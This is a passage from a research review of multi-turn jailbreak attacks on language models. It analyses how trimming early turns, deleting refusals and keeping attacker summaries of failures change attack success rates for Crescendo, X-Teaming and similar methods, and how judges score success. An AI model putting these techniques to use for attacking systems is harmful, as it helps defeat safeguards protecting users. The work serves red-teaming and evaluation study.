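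The two studies' results for new replies don't clearly conflict. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that four of five pasted conversations still worked. If the true success rate were 73.5%, the average for flattened messages in the 2026 study, at least four of five would succeed about 60% of the time. They also used a fixed list of criteria for each request to record only success or failure, so their test could have missed the loss of completeness that appears at a score of 5.

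The conversations also differ. In the Crescendo attacks, the target wrote its own replies, and the researchers wrote their messages without a search that depended on the turn format. In ContextualJailbreak, an attack model invented both sides of the dialogue, and the search may have come to rely on the invented agreement.

Other comparisons of formats have mixed results. In *M2S* (2025), converting multi-turn attacks into single prompts often preserved or raised their success rate. That method rewrites the conversation to suit the new format, which gives the single prompt an advantage that plain flattening lacks. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks in both formats and found average success rates of 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations.

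The averages in the 2024 study were similar, but individual models differed widely. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and in a third of cases only the single prompt worked. Both models are now outdated, but this difference is a reason not to expect the same answer for every model.

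### Support for compliance and recognition of harm

These experiments suggest that cutting context can have two effects. It can remove text that made compliance likely, as removing the first turn did for LLaMA-2. It can also make a harmful reply recognisable as harmful again, as the probe indicated for Llama 3. These effects need not occur together. Earlier work on single prompts found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, so making harm easier to recognise does not guarantee a refusal.

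Researchers disagree about whether a longer history hides harm from the model. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, extended the study of representations to three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and three attacks, including Crescendo. They looked for a direction in each model's representations that separates attacks from harmless dialogues. They measured the separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless dialogue. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

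The separation became clearer as the attacks progressed, and removing the conversation history or flattening it into one message generally weakened it. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm. On that interpretation, the model represents harm more clearly as the attack progresses, but this representation is only weakly connected to refusal.

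Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's final reply with a probe trained on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, and their clearest results came from directions derived from multi-turn attacks. A probe trained only on single exchanges could miss a signal that takes another form in a long conversation. But the multi-turn directions may also reflect differences in topic or style between the attacks and the harmless dialogues, and Husieva and Alvarez did not test whether the signal affects the model's behaviour.

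Another study suggests that the effect of history depends on the target model. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that uses a model's internal response to the user's messages, without the replies. For successful Crescendo attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the detector's AUROC was 0.50 when it scored the messages one at a time and 0.32 when it scored them all together, so with more history it tended to rate the attacks as more harmless than ordinary conversations. For attacks written by people, scoring the messages together lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.74 on Llama and raised it from 0.56 to 0.59 on Qwen2.5 7B, though both Qwen values are close to chance.

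Removing the same earlier turns could therefore make a harmful reply easier to recognise but a harmful request harder. For example, a Crescendo message that asks the model to expand on its last answer contains almost no sign of its purpose once that answer is removed.

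## The view that much of the early conversation can go

Many attacks still work without their opening messages. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues reported that replaying roughly the last half of the user messages from a successful attack was enough, on average, to bring the target model back to the same score.

Later messages in an attack may still depend on earlier ones, but only on recent ones. The last message, for example, might work with only the one or two before it, even if the start of the conversation is removed.

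### The effective horizon

To measure that distance, Wei and colleagues pick a turn $j$ in a finished attack, where the judge gave the score $v_j$. For each $k$ from 1 to $j$, they replay the last $k$ user messages up to that turn. The judge scores the outcome as $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$. The effective horizon is the smallest $k$ that recovers the original score:

$$H_{\text{eff}}(q_{1:j}) = \min\{\,k \in \{1,\ldots,j\} : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \varepsilon\,\}$$

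The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest drop in score that still counts as recovery. The effective-horizon ratio, $H_{\text{eff}}/j$, makes attacks of different lengths comparable. A ratio of 1 means only the full sequence recovered the score.

In this invented example, a four-turn attack ends with a score of 5 out of 5, the tolerance is zero, and the replays go as follows.

| Messages replayed | Score | Recovers the original 5? |
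|---|---|---|
| Fourth only | 3 | No |
| Third and fourth | 5 | Yes |
| Second to fourth | 4 | No |
| All four | 5 | Yes |

The effective horizon is 2 and the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. The three-message replay did worse than the two-message replay, which can happen because the target's replies vary, but only the shortest successful replay counts. If all four replays had failed, the horizon would be undefined.

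Wei and colleagues describe a real case with a similar pattern. A five-turn attack scored 5 only at its last turn. The last message scored 4 when replayed alone and 5 when replayed with the turn before it. The attack therefore needed only its last two turns to score 5, which gives a horizon of 2 and a ratio of 0.4.

### How much of the history the replays needed

The main measurements cover two attack methods. In X-Teaming, several language-model agents plan the attack and revise its messages. TROJail uses a single model that its developers trained to carry out attacks. Wei and colleagues ran each method on 200 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, with at most five turns per attack. They then measured the horizon of the final turn in each successful attack.

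X-Teaming attacked Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o judged the attacks on a five-point scale, and only a 5 counted as success. TROJail attacked Llama 3.1 8B and counted an attack as successful only if a HarmBench classifier gave it a score above 0.9. Both target models date from 2024, so the ratios describe older models.

This sample contained few successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, so the researchers ran X-Teaming again on 1,500 requests and obtained 111. The last column of the table is the ratio multiplied by the number of turns.

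| Successful attacks | Average ratio | Average number of messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, two turns | 0.73 | 1.5 of 2 |
| TROJail, two turns | 0.68 | 1.4 of 2 |
| Both methods, three or more turns | About 0.5 to 0.6 | Depends on length |
| X-Teaming, five turns (larger run) | 0.51 | 2.6 of 5 |

A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the averages reveal how many of these attacks needed just the last message. If $p$ is that share, then for X-Teaming:

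$$0.5\,p + 1\,(1 - p) = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.54$$

The same calculation for TROJail gives 0.64. The last message alone was therefore enough in about 54% of two-turn attacks in the first case and 64% in the second, and the rest needed both messages.

The ratio falls as attacks get longer, partly because its lowest possible value drops from 0.5 for two-turn attacks to 0.2 for five-turn attacks. The number of messages needed rises with length, from about 1.5 in two-turn X-Teaming attacks to 2.6 in five-turn ones.

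An average of 0.51 is also a poor guide to any particular attack. The average would be about the same if every five-turn attack needed two or three messages, or if half of them needed one message and the other half four. Working out the effect of cutting a conversation to its last two messages would require the whole distribution.

Failed attacks gave similar ratios. Wei and colleagues cut off each failed X-Teaming attack at its highest-scoring turn and measured how many messages it took to reach that score again. In the larger run, for attacks that peaked at a score of 4, the average ratio was 0.73 when the peak came at the second turn and 0.53 when it came at the fifth.

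### How chance could shorten the horizon

Chance affects the result of each replay, and the horizon is set by the shortest replay that succeeds. A five-turn attack has four shortened versions, so a lucky success with any of them makes some early turns look unnecessary.

An invented example illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose the full five-message sequence recovers the score 80% of the time, but every shorter sequence does so only 30% of the time. The early turns clearly matter in this case. Yet if each version gets one independent replay, at least one of the four shorter ones succeeds in 76% of attacks. The average ratio, leaving out attacks with no successful replay, is 0.53, close to the 0.51 that Wei and colleagues found.

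This doesn't show that their result is an artefact. The effect would be small if the target's replies barely changed between replays, and chance can also lengthen the horizon when a short sequence that usually works happens to fail. But we can't tell from an average near one half whether the early turns added nothing or made success much more reliable. The 54% figure is ambiguous in the same way, because the last message alone might always work for about half of the two-turn attacks or work about half the time for all of them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates.

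Another study gives some idea of how unreliable replays can be. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) tried to locate the user messages responsible for an unsafe reply. For comparison, they also replayed 182 unsafe conversations with every user message intact, while the target wrote new replies from a certain turn onwards. One judge found the unsafe ending again in 99 replays (54%), and another in 51 (28%).

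Some of the 182 cases were doubtful to begin with, since two human annotators agreed on an unsafe or partly unsafe outcome in only 117. The conversations and most of the models also differ from those in the horizon study. Even so, resending the same messages with nothing removed often failed to produce the same result. So one failed replay after removing a turn is weak evidence that the turn was necessary. The gap between the two judges is also a problem, because the horizon depends on the judge too.

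The average also excludes attacks for which no replay recovers the score, because Wei and colleagues leave the horizon undefined in those cases. They don't report how often this happened. These may be the attacks that depended most on the target's original replies, in which case excluding them makes early history look less important. For example, adding 20 such attacks, each with a ratio of 1, to the 111 five-turn attacks would raise the average from 0.51 to 0.59.

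### Early turns and middle turns

Wei and colleagues removed messages only from the start of a conversation. If a five-turn attack needs only its first and last messages, every replay without the first message fails. The horizon is then 5 and the ratio is 1, even though the attack would work without the middle three messages. The ratio can therefore overstate how many messages an attack needs, and it doesn't show which of the remaining messages matter.

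The one-turn deletion test by He and colleagues does cover the middle. They estimate the contribution of turn $t$ as the fall in the judge's harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the target answers the final message without that turn:

$$c_t = J(r_T) - J(r'_T)$$

If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.15, for example, the turn's contribution is 0.8.

In this test, He and colleagues found that 52.9% of the turns before the last were unnecessary in successful attacks. This figure isn't directly comparable with the result that half of the messages are enough, which also counts the last message. If we count only the earlier messages, the five-turn attacks in the horizon study kept 1.6 of four on average, so about 61% could go.

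Chance may affect the one-turn test less than its design suggests. He and colleagues report running their target models at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. If they did so in this test too, random variation explains little of the difference between the original and new replies. But they also replaced the deleted turn with a short note saying that a round of dialogue was missing, and the note itself could change a borderline reply. They call their estimate an approximation because turns interact and the edited conversation is unlike a normal one.

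They also found that the role of a turn depends on the target model. gpt-oss 20B required more cautious opening messages than Qwen2.5 7B. Five-turn attacks on gpt-oss 20B rarely succeeded after a refusal in the first two turns, whereas attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover. A turn that is redundant against one model may therefore be necessary against another.

Subramanian and colleagues controlled for chance more strictly when they built their dataset. They replaced selected user messages, or parts of them, with neutral text, replayed the conversation, and discarded any trial in which the unedited version did not exactly reproduce the original. Of 1,217 unsafe conversations, 632 contained a passage whose replacement lowered the unsafe score by at least 0.40. In another 579, no replacement had enough effect to count as evidence.

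We would expect to see the second group if several turns often have the same effect, so that removing one makes little difference. But many of these conversations may not have been harmful. In the part of the dataset that people checked, both annotators confirmed an unsafe outcome for only 41.9% of this group, compared with 84.2% of the conversations with a decisive passage.

Deletion tests only partly match human judgments of which turns matter. Subramanian and colleagues compared their annotators' choices with those of a leave-one-turn-out (LOTO) baseline. In the 117 conversations that both annotators judged at least partly unsafe, the baseline's selection included at least one turn from each annotator's list of essential turns 70.9% of the time, compared with 34.8% for random selection.

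### Continuing from a shorter history

If early messages were merely unnecessary, keeping them would do an attacker no harm. Wei and colleagues found that it can. They ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, another method that adapts its messages during the conversation, on 159 HarmBench requests against six models. Attacks that had not succeeded after five turns received up to five more. The researchers compared three versions of the history at the point of continuation:

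- the whole failed conversation;
- the conversation up to its highest-scoring turn;
- only the most recent messages needed to recover the score at that turn, or everything up to that turn if no shorter sequence worked.

The table shows how many percentage points the extra turns added to the ASR. Each cell gives the result for X-Teaming, then for ActorBreaker.

| Target model | Whole history | Up to the best turn | Shortened history |
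|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 13.2 / 20.8 | 15.7 / 20.1 | 22.6 / 22.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1 / 22.0 | 11.3 / 23.9 | 15.1 / 27.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.1 / 10.7 | 3.1 / 8.8 | 10.7 / 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10.1 / 4.4 | 13.2 / 5.7 | 18.9 / 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2 / 6.9 | 11.3 / 6.9 | 20.1 / 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.2 / 20.1 | 8.2 / 19.5 | 17.0 / 23.9 |
| Average | 8.8 / 14.2 | 10.5 / 14.2 | 17.4 / 19.2 |

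Dropping the turns after the best point added only 1.7 points for X-Teaming and nothing for ActorBreaker. Those turns had failed to improve the score, but they were not necessarily refusals, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of deleting refusals.

Shortening the history before the best turn added another 6.9 percentage points for X-Teaming and 5.0 for ActorBreaker, or about 11 and 8 more requests out of 159 for each model. The shortened history did best in all twelve combinations of attack and model, which is unlikely to be chance, though some margins were small. For ActorBreaker on Qwen3 30B-A3B, it beat the history up to the best turn by only three requests.

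The gains in the table also depend on how many attacks had already succeeded. X-Teaming succeeded on 80.5% of requests against Llama 3.3 70B in its first five turns, so the gain of 15.1 points is 77% of the remaining requests. Against GPT-5.6 Luna it had succeeded on only 13.8%, so the larger gain of 20.1 points is 23% of the remaining requests.

Wei and colleagues also varied the length of both phases. When the first phase lasted two, three or four turns, the shortened history again gave the highest final ASR, on average 8.2 points above the whole history. They varied the number of extra turns on two models, and the advantage appeared after one extra turn.

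They conclude that unneeded history can also hinder an attack's continuation. The results fit that conclusion, but the histories differed in more than length. The attack continued from the shortened history only if its fresh replies reached the best score again. Replies that pass this test may be a better starting point regardless of the conversation's length. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would also have to replay the full history up to the best turn, with fresh replies and the same number of tries.

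Those test replays are also extra requests to the target, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a higher success rate may just reflect a larger search budget. For ActorBreaker, the shortened history averaged 8.6 requests per attack, compared with 6.1 for each of the other two, so extra tries could explain part of its gain. This is less likely for X-Teaming, where the shortened history averaged 16.3 requests and the others 17.1 and 16.6. But an attack stops when it succeeds, so a low average doesn't prove that the same number of tries was available to each.

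### Finding an attack and repeating it

A replay starts with messages that already exist, so it can't show whether the attacker needed the early turns to write them. In the real five-turn case above, the attack model wrote the last two messages after seeing how the target answered the first three. A ratio of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean the attacker could have started with those two messages.

The continuation comparison comes somewhat closer to testing discovery, because the attack model had to write new messages after the cut. But the messages it continued from came out of the longer conversation, so the early turns had already helped shape the attack. A direct test would have an attack model write the later messages without seeing the early exchange. If it did as well as a model that had seen everything, the early turns would be unnecessary for finding the attack too.

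### Why the three-message attack needed its first turn

In the turn-skipping test by Russinovich and colleagues, removing the first of three messages cut the probability that the target would comply with the last from 99.9% to 17.3%. The 17.3% assumes that the target had complied with the second message. In a replay, the target would first have to comply with that message without the opening, and the probability of that was 36.2%. If a refusal there ended the attack, replaying the last two messages would work about 6% of the time. By this measure, the attack would usually need all three messages and have a ratio of 1.

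The averages from the horizon study are consistent with attacks like this one, since over a third of the two-turn attacks needed their full history. The wording of the last message probably explains much of why some attacks need their history and others don't. In the three-message attack, the last message worked because the sensitive word appeared only in the earlier turns. In the five-turn X-Teaming case, the last message scored 4 out of 5 with no history.

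The probe results from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that even Crescendo may depend mostly on recent turns. In their conversations, the model's representation of the harmful reply usually changed most when the model received two turns instead of one. But they kept the target's original replies, which can carry content from earlier turns that a fresh replay would lose.

Wei and colleagues did not measure horizons for Crescendo. Measuring them on a current model, with several replays at each length, would help show whether attacks that keep referring back to the target's replies need more of their history.

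## Does a refusal left in the conversation make the next one likelier?

The case for deleting refusals assumes that a model that has refused once is more likely to refuse again. The door-in-the-face technique, which social psychologists have studied, relies by contrast on one refusal making the next less likely. Someone makes a large request that they expect the other person to refuse, then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the smaller one.

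*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. Each model received the small request either alone or after refusing a larger one. This comparison also tests deletion, because deleting the refused exchange leaves only the small request.

### Four ways to make the same request

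Jordan wrote 60 items with help from language models. Each small request asks for one negative opinion about a real institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. The larger version asks the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagrees. Every conversation ended with the small request, in one of four conditions:

- with no earlier turn;
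- after the larger version of the same request, which the model usually refused;
- after the larger version of a request on another topic, which it also usually refused;
- after a harmless factual question on the same topic, which it answered.

The model's own reply to the first message stayed in the history. Jordan ran each item ten times in each condition on each model, so every percentage comes from 600 conversations. Jordan used items that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four earlier trials, then measured its compliance again in new trials so that chance refusals in the earlier ones could not make the starting rate look too low.

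Two judge models, neither made by the target model's company, labelled each final reply without seeing the earlier turns. Under Jordan's strict rule, a reply counted as compliance only if both judges labelled it that way. Partial answers, requests for clarification and disagreements between the judges counted as non-compliance. Dropping the disagreements could have biased the comparison, because the judges disagreed more often in some conditions than in others. Jordan also labelled 100 replies by hand. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and Jordan agreed with them on 81 of the 89.

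For each item $i$, Jordan compared the share of compliant replies after an earlier turn with the share when the request came alone, and averaged the differences:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\left(\bar{p}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{p}_i^{\,\text{alone}}\right)$$

The 95% confidence interval is the middle 95% of 10,000 averages, each calculated from 60 items that Jordan drew at random from the set, allowing repeats. Drawing whole items matters because ten replies to the same request tend to be alike, so 600 conversations contain less information than 600 different requests would. For Opus 5, going from one repetition to ten reduced the margin of error only from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points, while going from ten items to 60 reduced it from 19.4 to 8.7.

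### What happened on the nine models

The first column of figures gives compliance with no earlier turn. The others give the change from that rate in percentage points.

| Model | No earlier turn | After an answered question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | −3.7 | +0.3 | +13.7 |
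| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | −15.7 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | −10.5 | −11.8 | −2.2 |

The figures for unrelated refusals come from a separate run with its own baseline. For every model, that baseline was within about two points of the one shown.

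A harmless question and its answer earlier in the conversation lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. This counts against the idea that one helpful reply leads to another. The harmless question was factual, which may have set a tone that made a blunt opinion less likely, but Jordan did not test this.

An unrelated refusal in the conversation raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 and clearly lowered it on five other models. Jordan's summary lists the remaining two, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, as models where compliance fell, but the drop on Sonnet 5 was not statistically clear and compliance on Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

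Every model complied more often after refusing the larger version of the same request than after either of the other earlier turns. The margin was sometimes tiny. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, complied 1.0% of the time after the related refusal and 0.3% of the time after the unrelated one.

We compare the related refusal with no earlier turn to estimate the effect of deleting it, and the effect differs by model. The refusal raised compliance on four Anthropic models, with a confidence interval of 28.2 to 45.0 points for Opus 5 and 4.8 to 22.7 for Opus 4.8. It lowered compliance on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The intervals for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash included zero. Deleting the refusal would therefore have made the small request less likely to succeed on four models and more likely on three.

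Even on those three models, the refusal may not have caused the drop. A harmless question that the model had answered lowered compliance slightly more on each of them, and almost twice as much on Haiku 4.5. Deleting the refusal would still help an attacker, but perhaps because that would leave no earlier turn in the conversation.

The Opus 5 result also needs caution, because both judges labelled the model's reply to the larger request a full refusal in only 57.5% of conversations, and many of the other replies already contained part of the ranking. After a full refusal, Opus 5 complied with the small request 42.3% of the time, compared with at least 97% after other replies. When Jordan kept only the full refusals and compared each item with its own baseline, the gain was still 33.7 points, or 27.0 if items with more refusals counted for more. That analysis selects conversations by how the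 model behaved, so it is less reliable than the main comparison.

### The missing control

Jordan points out that the design has no condition in which the model answers an unrelated question. With an unrelated refusal, unlike an empty history, the model has just refused something and the user has changed the subject. If an unrelated answered question lowered compliance just as much, the change of subject could explain the drop. If it had no effect, the refusal would be the more likely cause.

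This control would not fully explain the advantage of the related refusal. The larger request shares a topic with the small one and also makes the small one look like a concession, while the harmless question shares only the topic. To separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the apparent concession, Jordan would also need a refused request on the same topic that was not a larger version of the small one.

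### Requests closer to a jailbreak

Jordan ran a second experiment with requests from ten public test collections, leaving out the most clearly harmful ones. Six of the models received requests that they had sometimes refused and sometimes answered in earlier trials, which gave 399 model-request pairs. Each pair had one conversation per condition.

The gain disappeared here, with no model clearly more compliant after refusing a larger version of the request. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests the interval ran from −33.3 to +6.7. Answering a harmless question first had little effect. An unrelated refusal lowered compliance by roughly 6 to 28 points on all five models with at least 20 requests, according to the differences Jordan reports.

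This is closer to what Tang and colleagues would predict, since refusals had an effect that answered questions did not have. The unrelated request came from the same broad category as the final one, so the change of subject was probably smaller than in the main experiment. The estimates for individual models are rough because there was only one conversation per condition.

Jordan attributes the difference between the experiments to what the user asks for. Most refused requests in the test collections were for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 items were requests for only an opinion. Jordan suggests that models stay consistent with what their last refusal covered. A model that declined to say a ranking is objective can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but one that declined to write some code would contradict itself by writing a shorter version.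 This explanation fits both sets of results, but Jordan inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not test it directly.

Whether a refusal includes an offer to do something else may also matter, because an offer gives the next message something to refer to. Opus 5 made such an offer in 90.1% of its refusals of the larger request, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. Small requests that matched the offer succeeded more often, but the association disappeared once Jordan accounted for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

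### Do refusals have to go?

These results show that a refusal in the history does not always make the next one more likely. It might still do so for the messages Crescendo sends after backtracking, which usually reword the request for the same step. Jordan's follow-up instead asked for less than the model had refused. If models do stay consistent with what they refused, leaving the refusal in the conversation should raise the chance of another refusal more for a reworded request than for a smaller one. Deleting the refusal would then help an attacker more when the next message is a reworded request.

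Requests for harmful content also differ from opinions about advertising agencies. A refusal in the middle of a long attack follows several helpful replies, whereas Jordan's conversations had only one earlier turn.

In attack conversations where refusals stayed in the history, an early refusal was strongly associated with the attack failing. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, ran five-turn attacks in seven languages against six models from 2024. The overall attack success rate was 54.7%, but it was only 6.64% for the 29% of conversations in which the target refused the first message. These figures imply a rate of about 74% for the remaining conversations.

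Most of that gap could exist even if the refusals had no effect on later replies. The more dangerous a request is, the more often targets refuse it, and such requests would be harder to complete anyway. In this study, for instance, targets refused 49% of the opening messages taken from a public collection of direct questions but 12% of those people wrote for the tests. The measure also favours conversations without an early refusal. An attack counted as successful if any of the five replies was unsafe, so a conversation that opened with a refusal had only four chances. In English, 23.6% of attacks succeeded on the first reply.

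In a 2023 experiment cited by Jordan, Zeming Wei and colleagues added invented examples of refusals to the model's context and found that attacks succeeded less often. This supports the idea that refusals in the context make later ones more likely, but several invented examples are a stronger signal than one real refusal, and the models are now old.

### Deleting a refusal or trying again

Because backtracking combines deletion with another try, its benefit has to be split between the two. Suppose the target has just refused a message. Let $p_K$ be the probability that the next attempt succeeds if the refusal is kept, and $p_D$ the probability if it is deleted. Compared with giving up, backtracking adds $p_D$, which has two parts:

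$$p_D = \underbrace{p_K}_{\text{another try}} + \underbrace{(p_D - p_K)}_{\text{deleting the refusal}}$$

If the next attempt would succeed 20% of the time with the refusal left in and 30% of the time without it, backtracking adds 30 percentage points, but only 10 of those points come from deleting the refusal. Jordan's results suggest that deleting the refusal can even make the next attempt less likely to succeed when it is a smaller request.

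*MT-JailBench*, the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, partly separates these effects, because the researchers can hold the number of turns and exchanges constant while they swap parts of an attack.

The next table shows each attack's ASR with at most five turns and ten exchanges. Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if all three of their judges did. The FITD attack is named after the foot-in-the-door technique.

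| Attack | When it retries | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | After a refusal | 67.3% | 18.3% |
| FITD | After a refusal | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| ActorBreaker | After a refusal | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| Chain of Attack | When replies drift from the goal | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | When the score fails to beat its best so far | 59.8% | 25.2% |

Three of the attacks retry after a refusal, and their success rates against GPT-4o range from 17.6% to 67.3%, so retrying alone does not make an attack effective.

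How an attacker responds to a failed message still matters when the number of exchanges is fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept Crescendo's message writing but used X-Teaming's methods for rewriting failed messages and deciding when to move on. With up to 20 exchanges, the combined attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. On GPT-5, it raised Crescendo's ASR from 25.2% to 38.7%. On the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, its ASR was three to six points below Crescendo's.

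None of these results isolates the effect of deleting a refusal, because no version of the attacks retried with the refusal still in the conversation. In the framework as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a rewritten message replaces the failed one, so the refusal is always gone before a retry. When they swapped components between attacks, they also replaced Chain of Attack's backtracking with ordinary retrying, because the original rule did not fit the other attacks.

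### Keeping failed turns with the same number of queries

In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of keeping failed turns against deleting them in an actual attack. Their attack removes a turn from the target's history if it fails to raise a judge's risk score, but the attack model keeps a summary of what failed and why. They compared the full method with three altered versions, each limited to 20 queries per run, including deleted turns. They ran each request five times and counted it as a success if any run worked.

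| Failed turns in the target's history | What the attack model has | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | A summary that includes the failures | 51.1% |
| Deleted | The remaining conversation and the reasons for each failure | 48.3% |
| Deleted | The remaining conversation only | 36.1% |
| Kept | A summary that includes the failures | 35.6% |

Deleting failed turns raised the success rate by 15.5 points when the attack model kept its summary. The query limit was the same, so extra queries don't explain the gain. But when the attack model also kept no record of the failures, the success rate was almost as low as when the target kept the failed turns. An attacker who forgets what failed may keep sending similar messages, which would make a clean history of little use. The second and third rows are the most direct evidence for this, because they differ only in the reasons for failure, which added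 12.2 points.

The comparison between keeping and deleting failed turns still doesn't isolate the effect of refusals. A turn counts as failed if it does not beat the best score so far, so the failed turns, about half of the total, include answers that were merely unhelpful. Deleting them kept the conversation on the path the judge rated highest, so the gain may come from better steering as well as from fewer refusals. The version that kept failed turns also moved straight on after each one, while the others retried from the same point.

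Even the full method left some failures in the history. Most of its longer attacks ran out of retries, and after that it kept turns that had not raised the score. The measured benefit of deletion could therefore be smaller than the true benefit.

The results also come from only two tests, Llama 3 8B on the tasks from the Crescendo paper and GPT-4o on HarmBench, and both models are from 2024. The reported percentages imply that there are 15 Crescendo tasks. Because the average weights the two tests equally, a single Crescendo task changes it by more than three points. The gap of 15.5 points is large enough to take seriously, but Novikova and colleagues report no confidence interval for it.

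### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would compare replies to the same message with and without the refusal in the history, trying each version the same number of times. The researchers would start from conversations in which a current model has just refused, write the next message in advance, and not tell the judges which version they were scoring.

Four versions of the history would be enough to separate the main explanations:

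- the refused exchange stays in place;
- the refused exchange is missing;
- a harmless answered exchange on the same topic replaces it;
- a harmless answered exchange on another topic replaces it.

If a refusal makes further refusals more likely, the model should comply less in the first version than in any of the others. If a refusal hurts the attack only because it gives the next message nothing to build on, a harmless answer that is equally useless to the attacker should reduce compliance just as much. If compliance drops in all three versions with an exchange in that position, that would suggest the extra turn itself is the cause, as in Jordan's main experiment.

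The researchers would need to repeat the test with a reworded request and with a smaller one, because the existing evidence may differ between the two. They would also need more requests than Jordan used. If the effect varied between requests as much as it did for Opus 5, a margin of error of five points would require about 180 requests with ten replies each, three times as many as in the door-in-the-face study.

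In a second stage, the attack model could write its own messages while the experimenters independently vary whether the refusal stays in the target's history and whether it stays in the attack model's record. Novikova and colleagues came close to this design, but they never tested removing the failures from the attack model's record while leaving them in the target's history.

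## How coherence and task success are measured

An experimenter who deletes part of a conversation has to decide what counts as the attack surviving. It could mean any of four things:

- The target model did not refuse.
- Its reply stayed on the original request.
- The conversation was still coherent, so that each message made sense given the ones before it.
- The output was useful for the harmful task.

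Suppose a bakery tells its chat assistant not to reveal the recipe for its lemon cake. A user asks what layers a lemon cake usually has, then how the bakery's version differs, and finally how much of each ingredient goes into the second layer. An experimenter sends only the last message, without the first two turns. The assistant answers that the second layer of the atmosphere is mostly nitrogen and oxygen. It hasn't refused, so by the first meaning the attack survived. But without the earlier turns, the question no longer makes clear which second layer it means, and the reply is unrelated to cake and reveals none of the recipe.

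If the experimenter had kept the second turn, the assistant might have given quantities for the right layer but included ten times too much salt, and the attack would have failed only on usefulness.

### Checking for a refusal

The narrowest measure is the probability of the first word of the model's reply, which Russinovich and colleagues used when they skipped turns in a three-message attack. It estimates whether the model will comply, before there is any content to assess.

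A refusal detector checks the finished reply, in the simplest case by searching for stock phrases. This method can miss refusals and can also flag replies that are not refusals. In preliminary tests for *TROJail* (2025), Xiong, Li and colleagues used a list that includes everyday words such as "never" and "is not", so a long, helpful reply could count as a refusal.

A phrase search can also greatly overstate an attack's success rate (ASR). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests for each. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its ASR was 96.0% by a phrase search and 2.7% by a model judge that also assessed the content. The researchers read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

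Even a perfect refusal detector would count too many replies as successful jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used 330 GPT-4o mini replies to eight kinds of attack, including Crescendo. None was a refusal, but human annotators had marked only 73 as successful jailbreaks. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given more than four times that number.

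### Scoring what the reply contains

Judges that use a five-point scale assess a reply's content, but a single score doesn't show why the reply fell short. A score of 3 could mean a vague answer to the right question or a detailed answer to a slightly different one.

StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, separates refusal from quality. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal ($f = 1$) or not ($f = 0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score runs from 0 to 1:

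$$z = (1 - f)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A reply that isn't a refusal and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success.

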